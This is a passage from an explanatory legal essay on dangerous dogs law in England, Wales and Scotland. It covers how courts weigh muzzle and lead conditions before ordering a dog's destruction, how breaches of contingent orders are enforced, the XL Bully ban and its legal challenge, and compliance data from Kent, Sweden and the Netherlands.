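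Lord Carloway, Scotland's most senior judge, held that she did not have to. Parliament put the public safety test and its list of factors together in section 4, and he read them as a complete code for deciding whether a dog should die. Contingent orders are in a separate section, and a court turns to them only after it has decided to spare the dog. He found support in the government's explanatory notes to the 2014 changes, which describe a finding of danger as a reason for ordering destruction instead of making a contingent order. He also considered why Parliament softened the law in 1997. A Commons committee had wanted a limited discretion that stayed "tilted towards strictness", and counting conditions would make the law more lenient than Parliament had chosen.

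Later judges have found his next argument the most striking. If a court had to consider conditions when judging danger, he said, "it is doubtful whether a destruction order could ever be made", because an owner can always chain a dog to its kennel or keep it out of public places.

Lord Turnbull agreed with him, but Lord Drummond Young disagreed. He thought a contingent order was an alternative to outright destruction, and that a court had to choose between them. The dog now belonged not to Hunter but to a charity that could be relied on to muzzle it. Lord Drummond Young weighed this against the attack and the dog's age, and concluded, though he found the balance difficult, that the dog should still be destroyed.

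### Judging the dog under its conditions

Decisions of the Court of Appeal's criminal division support the opposite view, that restrictions count. In Baballa, one of the owner's four dogs bit somebody. The Crown Court also ordered the destruction of the other three, which were pit bulls that had bitten nobody. The Court of Appeal allowed the owner's appeal over those three because the judge should have asked whether the conditions of an exemption certificate would be enough to make them safe. In Hill, the judges also accepted that the only realistic way to show that the Staffordshire bull terrier was safe was to take a contingent order's restrictions into account, which could have helped Hill only if restrictions count.

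In Dawson, McGahey built on these cases with what the judges called the Fort Knox argument. If an owner had built an enclosure that the court was sure no dog could escape, she said, it would be perverse to call the dog inside a danger to the public. It is hard to see why a court should take the enclosure into account when judging danger but not a muzzle and a lead.

She also noted that a contingent order can require a male dog to be neutered if it "would be less dangerous" as a result. Parliament seems to have expected some dogs under these orders to be dangerous to some degree before the conditions took effect.

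She also argued that the rules were unfair. If the police prosecute the owner of a pit bull and win, the court should follow Baballa and consider the certificate's conditions before ordering the dog's destruction. If they do not prosecute, the same dog is dealt with under section 4B, where Golding requires the court to ignore those conditions. An owner who has committed no offence therefore faces the harder test, and would have a better chance of keeping the dog if convicted. The Golding judges accepted that this was a strong argument but thought the wording of section 4B left them no choice. Hunter avoids the inconsistency by applying the harder test to everyone.

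The two-step reading also has a gap in its logic. Under Grant, a court must decide whether the dog is a danger before it makes a contingent order, but that doesn't settle what the court may consider when deciding. A court could follow the same sequence by first asking whether this dog, muzzled and on a lead, would be a danger to the public, and then making the contingent order only if the answer was no.

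The wording of the test supports the same conclusion. The test is whether the dog "would" be a danger, which is a question about the future, and a pit bull that a court spares can go home only under a certificate that requires a muzzle. It could run loose in a park only if someone broke the law. Such breaches do happen, as Lightning's case shows, so a court has reason to consider how likely they are.

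Golding's distinction between the dog and the methods of control is also hard to maintain, because the Act requires courts to consider the keeper's fitness. The Golding judges described this as something inherent in the dog. Lord Drummond Young gave a more natural explanation, that a keeper matters because some dogs are safe only if somebody consistently uses the muzzle or lead. The judge in Dodsworth, who followed Grant, also said that fitness was highly relevant to whether the keeper would comply with the exemption conditions. A court that assesses fitness in this way is already taking the muzzle into account.

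In 2012, the High Court said in Sandhu that the keeper's character was irrelevant to whether a dog was a danger. Parliament reversed that in 2014, widening the inquiry beyond the dog's own nature. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same amendment confined courts to the dog's nature.

If a court can spare a dog only when it would be safe without conditions, the conditions need some other justification. *The Dangerous Dogs Act* (2023) points out that such a dog still faces destruction if its keeper breaks them, even if it remains no danger. The High Court said in Webb that the Act ultimately aims to eliminate prohibited types from the country, so Parliament may have wanted strict controls even on harmless dogs of those types. That reason does not apply to a Labrador or a Bull Mastiff, which the Act is not trying to eliminate. A court that has found such a dog safe off the lead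 has little reason to require a lead.

### Would counting conditions spare every dog?

Lord Carloway's argument assumes that conditions, once ordered, will hold. A simple formula shows what happens if they sometimes fail:

Yearly risk = (1 − b) × m + b × u

Here b is the share of the year when the conditions fail, m is the yearly risk of an attack while they hold, and u is the yearly risk while they fail. The total is an average of the two risks, weighted by how much of the year the dog spends in each state.

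A hypothetical dog has a one-in-five chance of attacking somebody in a year if nothing restrains it (u = 0.20), and a one-in-200 chance if a muzzle, a lead and a good fence are always in place (m = 0.005). Both figures are invented.

| Share of the time the conditions fail (b) | Days a year | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | about 4 | about 0.007 |
| 0.05 | about 18 | about 0.015 |
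| 0.20 | 73 | 0.044 |

If the conditions fail 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, the risk is about three times what it would be if they never failed, and about two-thirds of it comes from those days. A court that takes the conditions into account and accepts a risk of one in a hundred would spare this dog if its keeper lapsed four days a year, but would order its destruction if the keeper lapsed eighteen.

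The same formula applies to the chained dog. Suppose the chain is perfect while it is on, so m is zero. The risk is then b × u, which is 0.01 if the dog is off the chain 5% of the time. That is twice the risk from the same dog with an ordinary muzzle and lead that never fail. A severe condition makes a dog safe only if somebody complies with it, and a keeper may well find it harder to keep a dog chained for life than to muzzle it on walks.

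For the same reason, better equipment reduces the total risk less than a better keeper does. With b at 0.05, halving the risk under the conditions lowers the total from about 0.015 to 0.012, while halving the lapses lowers it to about 0.010.

The formula probably understates the danger from a dog like Lightning, because it treats a lapse as an ordinary day on which the dog is unrestrained. When Lightning got through the gate, he was free of the fence, the lead and the muzzle all at once, and he met another dog straight away. The formula also leaves out how bad an attack would be. No court in these cases has used figures, and none had a measured value for b.

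Even so, the Crown Court reasoned about Lightning in much the same way. It thought the danger would be much lower if the conditions were met, but it had evidence that they were not always met, and it knew that he had attacked on the only occasion when he was known to have been loose in public. It considered the conditions and still ordered his destruction. The judges in Hill and Lord Drummond Young in Hunter did the same. Lord Carloway said that the Bull Mastiff would have had to be destroyed even if the sheriff had been bound to consider a contingent order, which is evidence against his own prediction that courts could hardly ever order destruction.

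Since Parsonage, a keeper in England has had to propose the conditions and support them with evidence, so it is not enough that someone could chain the dog.

Two of Lord Carloway's arguments still have force. Courts may be too hopeful about b, since a keeper who stands to lose a dog will promise almost anything. That justifies demanding proof of past compliance, but not ignoring conditions altogether. He also said that Parliament designed these provisions as a deterrent, to protect the public from all dogs and not just the one in court. Some owners may not muzzle their dogs before a first bite if they expect a court to accept a muzzle afterwards. The formula leaves out this effect because it measures the risk from a single dog. But deterrence could have made little difference in Lightning's case, where the courts accepted that the owner was not to blame for the escape.

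### Why the Court of Appeal gave no answer

Lord Justice Stuart-Smith, with whom the other two judges agreed, said he would decide whether Golding was right only if he had to. He did not, because the Crown Court had considered the conditions anyway, although nobody at that hearing had argued about whether it should. The Crown Court had asked what would happen if Dawson complied rigorously and had not been reassured, so Dawson would have lost even if McGahey was right about the law.

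He was also unhappy that the court in Flack had stated its principles without analysing the Act, and that the prosecution had not been represented in either Flack or Baballa. In Dawson, neither the police nor the government had sent a lawyer, so nobody had argued against McGahey. He called this regrettable, since the point was likely to come up again.

This is a fair reason for caution, but it also weakens the decisions against counting conditions. Only the owner was represented in Grant. In Hunter, the Crown's lawyer did not contest the owner's reading of the Act, so Lord Carloway adopted an interpretation that neither side had argued for. Of these decisions, Golding is the most likely to have followed real argument from both sides.

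On the merits, Stuart-Smith leaned towards Grant and the majority in Hunter, whose reasoning he found "highly persuasive". He thought the 2014 amendments might have changed the position, because the factors they made compulsory concern how reliable the dog is, which might limit what else is relevant. But he did not think ordinary statutory interpretation gave a clear answer, and he noted that a judge in Killeen had called the Flack principles "uncontroversial" after the amendments were in force.

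Lady Justice Macur raised a different difficulty during the hearing, which was that a court might be acting unreasonably if it carried out its duty to order destruction without considering what would happen if it used its power to spare the dog. If spared, a prohibited dog would need a muzzle, a lead and a secure home.

Stuart-Smith had some sympathy with the Fort Knox argument too. It seemed unrealistic to ignore an enclosure that an owner had already built, and he distinguished between steps an owner has taken and steps that might be taken later, with or without a court order. This suggests a possible compromise, in which Dawson's padlocked gate would count but the muzzle that a new order would require might not.

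The compromise makes some sense under the formula, because a court can inspect a wall but has to take a promise on trust. But it would not separate reliable precautions from unreliable ones very well. A fence doesn't work if the gate is left open, and an owner who has muzzled a dog on every walk for five years has a better record than one who put up a fence last week. A court would do better to ask how likely each precaution is to fail, using the owner's past behaviour as evidence.

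McGahey's remaining arguments did not help Dawson. She said the Crown Court had demanded a guarantee from Lightning because he was a pit bull. The Court of Appeal replied that the test would be the same for a Labrador, a poodle or a Dalmatian that had been dangerously out of control. No dog can be guaranteed safe, but the lack of a guarantee matters more when the dog has already attacked. She also said the Crown Court had held the escape and the paperwork lapses against a blameless owner. The judges answered that these events were relevant only because they showed that accidents can happen.

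That last answer is hard to reconcile with Golding. If methods of control are separate from the dog's danger, their past failures should be separate too. Otherwise a court could use an open gate as evidence against a dog while refusing to hear about the padlock that now secures the gate. The Crown Court avoided this unfairness only because it considered both.

### The position after Dawson

Two later judgments from Flack's line of cases bear on the question. In Fitzgerald, two months after Dawson, the High Court said that a defendant could pass the public safety test by showing that the dog would be safe "either at all, or if released under a CDO with conditions". In Parsonage, in January 2025, the Court of Appeal quoted a passage from Killeen to the same effect. The Crown was represented in Parsonage, so Stuart-Smith's complaint about Flack and Baballa does not apply to it.

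Neither Fitzgerald nor Parsonage settles the issue in Dawson. Both followed convictions, and neither Yosser nor Rocco was a prohibited type. The High Court noted in Fitzgerald that courts have more flexibility with dogs like Yosser than with prohibited types. The Court of Appeal's judgment in Parsonage does not mention Dawson or Golding. Whether a muzzle counts still depends on where the case is heard and how it reached the court.

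| Type of case | Do conditions count when the court judges danger? |
|---|---|
| England and Wales, after a conviction | Yes, under Flack, Baballa and Parsonage |
| England and Wales, without a conviction (section 4B) | No, under Golding, though the Court of Appeal may yet disagree |
| Scotland | No, under Hunter |

Lower courts in England and Wales have to follow Golding in section 4B cases until the Court of Appeal or Parliament changes the rule. An owner in Dawson's position should still bring evidence about the muzzle, the lead and the fence, because the court must decide whether the owner is a fit and proper person, and a record of careful control is about the best evidence of that. The owner should also ask the court to say what it would have decided if the conditions did count, because an appeal on this point won't help if, as in Dawson, the decision would have been the same.

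## Merseyside Police v Doyle: when the conditions are broken

Under a section 4A(4) order, a dog "shall be destroyed" unless its owner keeps it under proper control. The Act does not specify who decides that the owner has failed, or who then takes the dog. The High Court answered those questions in Chief Constable of Merseyside Police v Doyle in 2019, twenty-two years after Parliament created the order.

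### Eddie's walk

In October 2016 Andrew Doyle's dog Eddie, a Staffordshire bull terrier cross, injured a man in Huyton, Liverpool. The following March, magistrates convicted Doyle of the aggravated offence and gave him a twelve-month conditional discharge, so he faced no punishment unless he offended again within the year. They also made a contingent destruction order, which required Eddie to wear a muzzle and stay on a lead in public. He also had to wear the muzzle in the back garden unless the fence on one side was made of concrete panels.

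Just before midnight on 21 February 2018, police officers saw Doyle out with two dogs. One was Eddie, who had no lead or muzzle, as Doyle later accepted. Eddie hurt no one that night and was not dangerously out of control.

The police asked the magistrates' court to find that Doyle had disobeyed the order. They then asked it to appoint the chief constable and a vet to destroy Eddie, and to make Doyle hand the dog over within seven days and pay £100 towards the cost.

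District Judge Andrew Shaw refused in August 2018. He accepted that destruction was the intended sanction for a breach, but found no lawful way to impose it. The Act did not let the police seize a dog for a breach alone, and the order did not name anyone to kill Eddie. Breaking a contingent order is also not an offence, although disobeying the milder control order under the 1871 Act is. Shaw also pointed out that an owner might not know about a breach, for instance if someone else walked the dog without its muzzle.

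If Shaw was right, a contingent order did almost nothing until the dog got dangerously out of control again, and by then the police could prosecute the owner anyway.

### How the High Court filled the gap

Doyle's barrister argued that only Parliament could fill the gap in the Act. The High Court disagreed, because it found the missing power in section 4A(6), which applies some of the rules for immediate destruction orders to contingent ones. These rules include the court's power to appoint someone to kill the dog and to require whoever has the dog to hand it over. The magistrates had not used this power when they made Eddie's order, but the Act does not prevent a court from using it later. Waiting may even be sensible, since the dog could have moved to another police force's area by the time of a breach.

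The High Court also had to decide how the police could bring the case back. Doyle's side argued that the order followed from a criminal conviction, so the magistrates could not use their civil powers to enforce it. The High Court replied that the conviction is only a precondition for making the order. A contingent order protects the public rather than punishing the owner, so it belongs to the magistrates' civil work. The police could therefore start with a complaint, the usual way to open a civil case in a magistrates' court. The High Court thought section 4A(4) might itself allow such a complaint. If it did not, section 63 of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 did, because it lets magistrates give effect to their civil orders and suspend or rescind them.

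In practice the procedure runs as follows:

1. The police make a complaint to the magistrates that the owner has not kept to a condition.
2. If the owner disputes this, the magistrates decide whether a breach is more likely than not.
3. If there was a breach, they decide whether to carry out the order, vary it, suspend it or revoke it.
4. If they decide to carry it out, they appoint someone to kill the dog and order whoever has it to give it up. The owner can appeal.

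So a breach does not automatically lead to the dog's destruction, despite the word "unless". In the third step, the magistrates make a fresh decision on the facts at the time of the hearing, which may be years after the original order. They consider why the owner broke the condition, for how long and in what way. They will probably also have to apply the public safety test again. A dog that was young and strong when the court made the order may be old and lame by the time of the breach.

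Magistrates should ordinarily have the dog destroyed, though, if the failure was more than "trivial, accidental or momentary" and nothing important has changed since the order. The police have to prove the breach, but after that the owner in practice needs a good explanation or a change of circumstances. This seems fair, because the court has already decided that the dog should live only under conditions, and an owner who has ignored them without excuse has given it no reason to be more lenient the second time. The exception for momentary lapses would cover an ordinary dog under a section 4A(4) order that spent a few seconds without its muzzle, as Dempsey did in 1992. The magistrates also have to consider the reasons for the breach, which deals with Shaw's worry about the owner who knew nothing.

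### What Doyle left open

The High Court did not decide whether Eddie should be killed. Nobody had asked it to decide in the magistrates' place, and it expressed no view on what they should do. It expected to send the case back to them, but after the judgment the two sides reached an agreement that made this unnecessary. Because of Eddie's age and condition, the police no longer wanted him killed at once. He stayed alive under the contingent order, which remained in force.

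Shaw had also asked whether magistrates could punish an owner for disobeying a contingent order. Section 63(3) of the 1980 Act lets them make a person who disobeys certain orders pay money, or jail them for up to two months. The High Court said it did not need to answer Shaw's questions any further, so it remains unclear whether an owner in Doyle's position risks any personal penalty. Doyle broke the order eleven months into his conditional discharge, but the breach was not an offence, so it could not count against him under the discharge. The order may be a rather weak deterrent for an owner who does not much care about the dog.

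The procedure is also slow. The police complained to the magistrates six weeks after seeing Eddie, and Shaw gave his decision four and a half months after that. The High Court found a way to make an owner hand over a dog, but only once magistrates have heard the complaint. It did not identify any power for an officer to take a dog off the street just because it has no muzzle on. If the breach shows that the dog is dangerous, the public has to rely on the owner in the meantime.

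### Yosser: a breach with a bite

A complaint is unnecessary if the dog has hurt somebody, because the police can prosecute the owner for a new offence. They did this with Yosser's owner, Robert Fitzgerald. On 20 January 2022, magistrates made a contingent order that required a muzzle and a lead of no more than 1.5 metres in public. Yosser bit the woman in the street on 22 February. Fitzgerald pleaded guilty, and a district judge ordered Yosser's destruction, partly because a contingent order was already in place.

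When the Crown Court upheld that decision, it stressed that Yosser had been before a court only a month before the bite. Lord Justice Coulson thought the Crown Court might have treated the breach as a "trump card", which would have been wrong in principle. The High Court drew on Doyle and held that a court sentencing an owner after a breach must still consider all the circumstances. If the owner proposes conditions that differ from the old ones, the court must explain why they would not work, as it would for a dog with no previous order. The breach will sometimes outweigh the other circumstances, but a court can conclude that only after considering them.

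Coulson also widened the exception in Doyle. The 2019 judgment refers to a material change since the original order. He said courts must carefully consider any change, "whether actual or proposed", so an owner can rely on a plan that has not been carried out yet. The plan for Yosser was to give him to the owner's brother. In support, Coulson cited R v Smith, a Court of Appeal case from September 2023. Smith's dog had behaved considerably worse than Yosser, and two earlier official warnings had been breached, yet the court made a contingent order because a suitable new owner was available.

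This approach makes sense because a breach can be evidence about the owner rather than the dog. Yosser left tooth marks on an arm, so he was not wearing an effective muzzle. The bite was therefore little evidence that he was unsafe in a muzzle, but considerable evidence that Robert Fitzgerald would not reliably put one on him. According to Fitzgerald's brother, Fitzgerald had been self-medicating and had undiagnosed kidney failure around the time of the attack that led to the first order. A new owner directly addressed that problem, whereas the same muzzle condition with the same owner would have repeated an arrangement that had lasted a month. The High Court therefore kept the muzzle and lead conditions and changed the owner.

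### Bleu: a breach by the owner of a banned dog

The law is stricter with prohibited dogs such as Bleu, the good-tempered pit bull type from Stronge. Taking a dog like Eddie out without a muzzle is not in itself an offence, but doing so with an exempted pit bull is an offence under section 1, which brings back the presumption in favour of destruction.

Jenner Stronge had kept Bleu under an exemption since 2017. On 23 February 2018, two days after the police saw Eddie, magistrates in Uxbridge sentenced Stronge for failing three times to keep Bleu muzzled and on a lead in public. They disqualified him from keeping a dog for five years and ordered Bleu's immediate destruction. Bleu failed the public safety test only because Stronge was not a fit and proper person.

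Stronge did not appeal at the time, which he blamed on bad legal advice. He also did not obey the court's order to take Bleu to Wimbledon police station. A court convicted him of that in April 2019, and the police seized the dog in October. The Crown Court then agreed to hear a late appeal against the destruction order. By then Stronge accepted that no court was likely to trust him with Bleu, so he needed somebody else to take charge of the dog.

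Yosser's owner had solved the same problem by offering his brother as keeper. Stronge could not do this, because under Webb a new keeper had to be in charge of the dog already. He did not know where the police were keeping Bleu, so he could not find out whether anyone at the kennels was willing to be the keeper. His solicitors asked the police to ask the staff, but the police did not. The solicitors then asked the police to move Bleu to kennels run by the charity Dogs Trust, where a member of staff could take charge of him before the appeal. The police refused, and Stronge challenged the refusal in the High Court.

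Doyle lost in the High Court in March 2021. In the judgment, which The National Archives publishes, the deputy judge Roger ter Haar held that the police had seized Bleu to carry out the destruction order if no appeal succeeded, and to let experts examine him if necessary. Moving him to help one side win its appeal was not a lawful use of their power to seize him. The Crown Court still had to decide the appeal, so the High Court did not order Bleu's death. But ter Haar thought it overwhelmingly probable that a healthy dog with an excellent temperament would now die because of his owner's failings.

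The rule that counted against Bleu makes it harder to evade the ban on giving away prohibited dogs, because without it any willing volunteer could take over a dog after a breach. The government told a Commons committee in 2019 that the ban stops gang members from passing fighting dogs around. But the rule works erratically. A pit bull called Stella survived because Carolyne Pharaoh, who owned the kennels where Stella had spent more than a year, had worked on the dog's behaviour and offered to keep her. Exeter Crown Court could accept Pharaoh because she was already in charge of Stella. Some police forces had also agreed to the kind of transfer that Stronge wanted. Bleu had worse prospects than Eddie or Yosser, although he was the only one of the three that had never shown any aggression.

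### How breaches come to light

The 1991 Act does not make anyone responsible for checking whether owners comply with a section 4A(4) order. Doyle's breach came to light because officers happened to see Eddie. Yosser's victim called the police, so that breach came to light only after the harm the order was meant to prevent, as did the breach when Lightning escaped. If Doyle had left Eddie unmuzzled in the garden, hardly anyone but the neighbours could have known. The environment department, DEFRA, keeps a register of exempted dogs, but it cannot show whether a dog wears its muzzle on walks.

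Sweden has a similar gap and better data. Its 21 county administrative boards can order an owner to muzzle a dog or keep it on a lead, and an owner who disobeys commits an offence. Sarenbo and Striwing (2023), in *En första kriminologisk inblick i lagen (2007:1150) om tillsyn över hundar*, collected the reports, decisions and prosecutions under this law. They found that the boards do not follow up their decisions, because they have neither the task of doing so nor rules for it, so the public is left to report breaches. In 2021 the boards received 4,240 reports about dogs and made 341 orders, bans and other decisions. That year, 26 people received court judgments for offences under the law and another 6 accepted a penalty from a prosecutor. The usual offence was disobeying a lead or muzzle order, and there was often a victim.

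Dividing 32 by 341 gives about 9%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how many Swedish owners disobey, because the people in court in 2021 may have broken orders from earlier years, a few of them had committed other offences, and nobody knows how many breaches went unreported. Sarenbo and Striwing argue that the prosecutions reflect how ineffective the orders are. Since 2008, letting a known biter run loose has not been punishable without an earlier order or ban, so the cases that reach the criminal courts are mostly ones where the authorities had already stepped in. These cases show that orders sometimes fail, but the court statistics don't include the orders that owners obey, so they cannot show how often orders work.

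### Studies of confiscated dogs

The largest relevant study, *Factors regarding the dog owner's household situation, antisocial behaviours, animal views* (van Herwijnen, van der Borg and colleagues, 2023), examined 374 reports on dogs that the Dutch authorities had confiscated for biting people or animals. Behaviour experts at Utrecht University wrote all the reports, mostly for the public prosecution service. The study compared 159 dogs from 2008–2010 with 215 from 2020 to mid-May 2022, and recorded which of thirty facts about the owner and household each report mentioned. One of these facts was an order to muzzle the dog and keep it on a short lead.

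| Period | Confiscated dogs | Files that mention a lead or muzzle order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 159 | 21 | 13% |
| 2020–2022 | 215 | 51 | 24% |
| Both | 374 | 72 | 19% |

The study counted orders for "this or previous dog", so some of the 72 owners may have had no order for the dog that bit. Owners with an order on file were also not necessarily breaking it when the dog bit. Van Herwijnen and colleagues report that owners often complied poorly with the orders, but give no figure.

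The rise from 13% to 24% is also hard to interpret. It might mean that more owners disobeyed, that the authorities issued more orders, or that officials recorded more. Van Herwijnen and colleagues warn about the last possibility, and their totals support it. The average file mentioned 2.7 of the thirty facts in the earlier period and 4.1 in the later one, an increase of about half. Mentions of muzzle and lead orders rose more, by about four-fifths, but fuller files could explain much of that rise.

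Other findings from the same files suggest how conditions fail. In 72% of cases the dog was roaming when it bit, which includes dogs that had escaped from home, and only 14% were on a lead. A muzzle order for walks doesn't protect people from a dog that gets out by itself. In 26% of the files someone other than the owner walked the dog, the situation that worried Judge Shaw. In 17% the owner was known or suspected to abuse drugs or alcohol, and such an owner may intend to use the muzzle but forget it.

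Van Herwijnen and colleagues also cite a Swedish finding that sounds much worse. In 33 of 77 cases (43%), the authorities had confiscated a dog after its owner disobeyed an order or ban. The figure comes from Sirkku Sarenbo's *Canines seized by the Swedish Police Authority in 2015–2016*, published in 2019, and covers bans as well as muzzle and lead orders. Because disobedience was the reason for taking those 33 dogs, the figure helps explain why the police seize dogs but shows very little about how many owners disobey.

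### Why these samples cannot give a breach rate

A breach rate is the number of owners who break their orders divided by the number who have orders. Studies of confiscated dogs do not contain the second number, because they leave out every dog whose owner obeyed the order and had no further trouble, and every dog whose owner broke it without anyone noticing.

Suppose the town of Ashby has 1,000 dogs under muzzle orders and the town of Barton has 10,000. In each town, 500 owners break the order, and 72 of their dogs bite someone and end up in the pound. A researcher who visits the two pounds finds 72 dogs in each, with the same histories, and can't tell from them that half of the owners in Ashby broke their orders but only one in twenty did in Barton.

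Comparing dogs under orders with other dogs would not solve the problem either, because authorities impose muzzles on dogs that have already caused trouble. Those dogs might bite more often than average even if the muzzles prevented most attacks.

To measure compliance, a researcher would have to start with the orders, for example by taking every contingent order that a group of courts made in a given year, visiting a random selection of the owners without warning, and recording breaches and bites for several years. The results would also give a value for the share of the time that conditions fail, which is the unknown in the risk formula applied to Lightning. Van Herwijnen and colleagues call for research on whether owners obey these orders and what effect the orders have.

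Someone must have the right to make unannounced visits, and Sweden has recently gone some way towards granting it. According to the Swedish parliament's notice *More stringent supervision of dogs that cause injury*, county boards have been able to enter homes to supervise dogs since 1 May 2026 and have wider powers to seize a dog immediately.

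## The XL Bully ban: conditions for thousands of dogs

Bleu and Lightning each had a court hearing before being exempted from the ban on pit bulls. Most XL Bullies did not need a hearing, because when the government banned the type in the winter of 2023–24, it let existing owners apply directly for a certificate of exemption.

The Court of Appeal's *Sophie Coulthard & Anor, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2025) sets out how the ban came in. From 31 December 2023, nobody in England and Wales could breed, sell or give away an XL Bully, and owners had to muzzle and leash their dogs in public. From 1 February 2024, it was a crime to have one without an exemption. Owners who had their dog put down before then could claim compensation. According to the BBC's *Kennelling banned dogs cost force £167k in a year*, an owner who wanted an exemption had to buy insurance, microchip the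 dog and pay £92.40. The dog also had to be neutered by a later deadline, which depended on its age.

Officials expected about 10,000 owners to come forward. The Independent's *XL Bully ban will cost £25 million in vet and kennel fees* reported in January 2025 that more than 55,000 dogs had been registered. No court had assessed these dogs' temperament or whether their owners were fit to keep them.

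Under *The Dangerous Dogs Exemption Schemes (England and Wales) Order 2015*, an owner who missed the deadline can register a dog only if a court makes a contingent destruction order. So an XL Bully whose owner applied in January 2024 could get a certificate automatically even if it was bad-tempered, while a gentle one whose owner applied in February needed a court order. The rules differ partly because magistrates could not have heard 55,000 cases in three months. Missing the deadline may also be some evidence that an owner is careless, but it is very weak evidence about the dog.

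Many of the late cases are easy to decide. A magistrate writing in *XL Bullies Before Court* (2025) saw no XL Bully cases for eighteen months and then four in one week. The police had examined all four dogs, found them playful and affectionate, and themselves asked the court for contingent orders, which it granted.

### Zeus and the missing certificate

Scotland's ban on keeping an XL Bully without an exemption followed a few months later, and applications for exemption closed on 31 July 2024. Shannon Kane had not applied by then. Her case in the Sheriff Appeal Court, *Shannon Kane against Procurator Fiscal, Tain* (2026), shows how an owner who misses the deadline can struggle to put that right.

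Police visited Kane on 18 October 2024 after a report of an unregistered XL Bully. She told them her dog, Zeus, was neither microchipped nor neutered. He was boisterous, she could not get a lead on him, and he had no muzzle. Officers took ten minutes to get him under control. They had a vet examine him, then returned him to her. Kane, who said she had "inherited" Zeus from her son, pleaded guilty that December to keeping a prohibited dog.

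The sheriff put off sentencing several times so that she could have Zeus neutered and microchipped and apply for a certificate. She had the dog neutered and microchipped by 11 April 2025 but still had no certificate. On 21 May the sheriff ordered Zeus's destruction, partly because she was no closer to applying seven months after the police visit.

She could not have applied, because after July 2024 the Scottish Ministers could accept an application only if a court had made a contingent order. The sheriff was waiting for a document that depended on an order he had not made. Nobody told him this at any of the hearings. When Kane's lawyers raised it on appeal, he accepted the point but stood by his decision. He thought that she had shown she was not a fit and proper person to be in charge of the dog by taking months over the microchip and the neutering and by having no muzzle for it.

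At the first appeal hearing, the judges noticed that the sheriff had sentenced Kane without a report on Zeus's temperament. They adjourned so that Kane could get one. The Court of Appeal in England had been less generous to Parsonage a few months earlier.

Elaine Henley, the behaviourist who had also assessed the Bull Mastiff in Hunter, wrote the report. At the start of her assessment, Zeus jumped over the dog gate that was meant to keep him in the kitchen. He had chewed through his muzzle the evening before. But Henley saw no fear or aggression in him, and he behaved well around local children and the neighbours' two dogs. She thought his behaviour during the police visit was normal for his age, and she rated the risk of aggression as low, though she could not rule it out.

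In February 2026 the appeal court considered the case afresh and replaced the sheriff's order with a contingent one. Zeus had no history of aggression. The judges said that Kane should have acted sooner, but that she had cooperated with Henley and nothing suggested she would ignore a requirement to muzzle Zeus and keep him on a lead. She had two months to apply for the exemption, which the Scottish Ministers could still refuse.

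The result seems right for a dog that had never hurt anyone, but some of the reasoning is weak. The court concluded that "it cannot be said" that Kane was not a fit and proper person, although the burden of proof was on her. The judges also did not discuss the chewed muzzle or the gate in their reasons, though both were evidence about how well the conditions would work in Kane's house. Under Hunter, a Scottish court is supposed to disregard the muzzle when it judges danger, but here the judges considered whether Kane would use one when they assessed her fitness.

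### The legal challenge to the ban

Sophie Coulthard and her campaign group, Don't Ban Me, Licence Me, asked the High Court to strike down the ban in England and Wales. Their lawyers challenged both the decision to ban the type and the way ministers had made it.

Mrs Justice Lang rejected most of the legal challenge to the ban in December 2024. Parliament had given ministers the power to ban a type that appeared to them to be bred for fighting, so the court could intervene only if ministers had made a legal error. According to Vet Times' *Campaigners lose XL bully ban legal challenge*, she also found enough evidence of "an alarmingly high level of fatal attacks" by XL Bullies and their crosses, even allowing for cases where the dog's type was in question.

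The campaigners did win on one point, which concerned the duty of public authorities to consider how their decisions will affect people with protected characteristics, such as disabled people. In autumn 2023 officials had dealt with this in a few lines, noting that they knew of no evidence that such people were more likely to own XL Bullies. A proper assessment in May 2024 found problems with the rule that an exempted dog may spend only 30 days a year away from its registered address. The rule is hard on an owner who needs long medical treatment elsewhere, and it makes it harder for a woman to escape domestic violence with her dog. Officials acknowledged that if she left the dog behind, the police might seize it and have it killed. They decided that the rule was justified anyway, because the authorities need to know where each dog lives.

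Lang held that ministers had broken the law by assessing these effects so late, but she left the ban in place. A court must normally refuse a remedy if the mistake very probably made no difference, and she was satisfied that ministers would have made the same orders.

The appeal concerned only an exception to that rule, for reasons of "exceptional public interest". Cathryn McGahey, who also represented Kayleigh Dawson, argued that the exception should apply because the orders created criminal offences, and people could have been convicted between February and May 2024 under rules that ministers had not yet properly assessed. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in December 2025. Lord Justice Singh said that no type of case qualifies for the exception automatically, and that the orders had been valid all along because no court had set them aside. Quashing them would also have given a "windfall"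 to somebody convicted in 2025, long after officials had done the assessment properly. Neither court had to decide whether the ban was reducing attacks.

### Dogs that never reached a court

The case law sets out what a judge must do before ordering a dog's death, but police figures suggest that most seized dogs that die never come before a judge, because their owners give them up.

Kent Police published similar tables of outcomes for 2024 and 2025. Both cover every breed seized under the 1991 Act. Some cases run from one year into the next, so the outcomes do not add up to the number of dogs seized.

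| Kent | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs seized | 329 | 322 |
| Killed at the owner's request | 143 | 131 |
| Killed by court order | 4 | 19 |
| Returned on a contingent order | 21 | 47 |
| Killed because the owner did not obtain the exemption | not listed | 5 |
| Returned with no further action | 26 | 50 |

Owners' requests account for at least 95% of the killings in 2024 and about 85% in 2025. (The 2024 figure for court orders is doubtful, because Kent's own breakdown by breed lists seven such deaths, not four.)

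Courts usually spared the XL Bullies they ruled on. Over the two years, Kent returned 32 of them on contingent orders and killed 6 by court order, while owners gave up another 154 to be killed. Courts might have spared a smaller share of those 154, because owners with a gentle dog and a secure garden are probably more likely to fight the case, and some of the people who gave up a dog may have been frightened of it. But if only half of the 154 would have passed the public safety test, 77 dogs from one county were killed when their owners could legally have kept them.

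Kent's figures don't record why owners gave up. Contesting a case means a long wait, and perhaps a prosecution, with no guarantee of getting the dog back. Some owners may also have given up too early. Of 193 dogs that Kent's specialist officers examined in kennels in 2025 as suspected banned types, 81 turned out not to be banned.

A court had found each of the five dogs in the second-to-last row safe, but they died because their owners did not complete the exemption by the two-month deadline. They account for 5 of the 52 contingent orders in the 2025 table, or about one in ten. But many of those orders must have concerned ordinary breeds, which need no exemption. Kent's breakdown shows only 20 XL Bullies and pit bulls going home on contingent orders, and adding the five that died would make the rate 5 out of 25. Both figures start from the orders, unlike the studies of confiscated dogs, but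 they cover only the initial paperwork and surgery, not whether anyone uses the muzzle afterwards.

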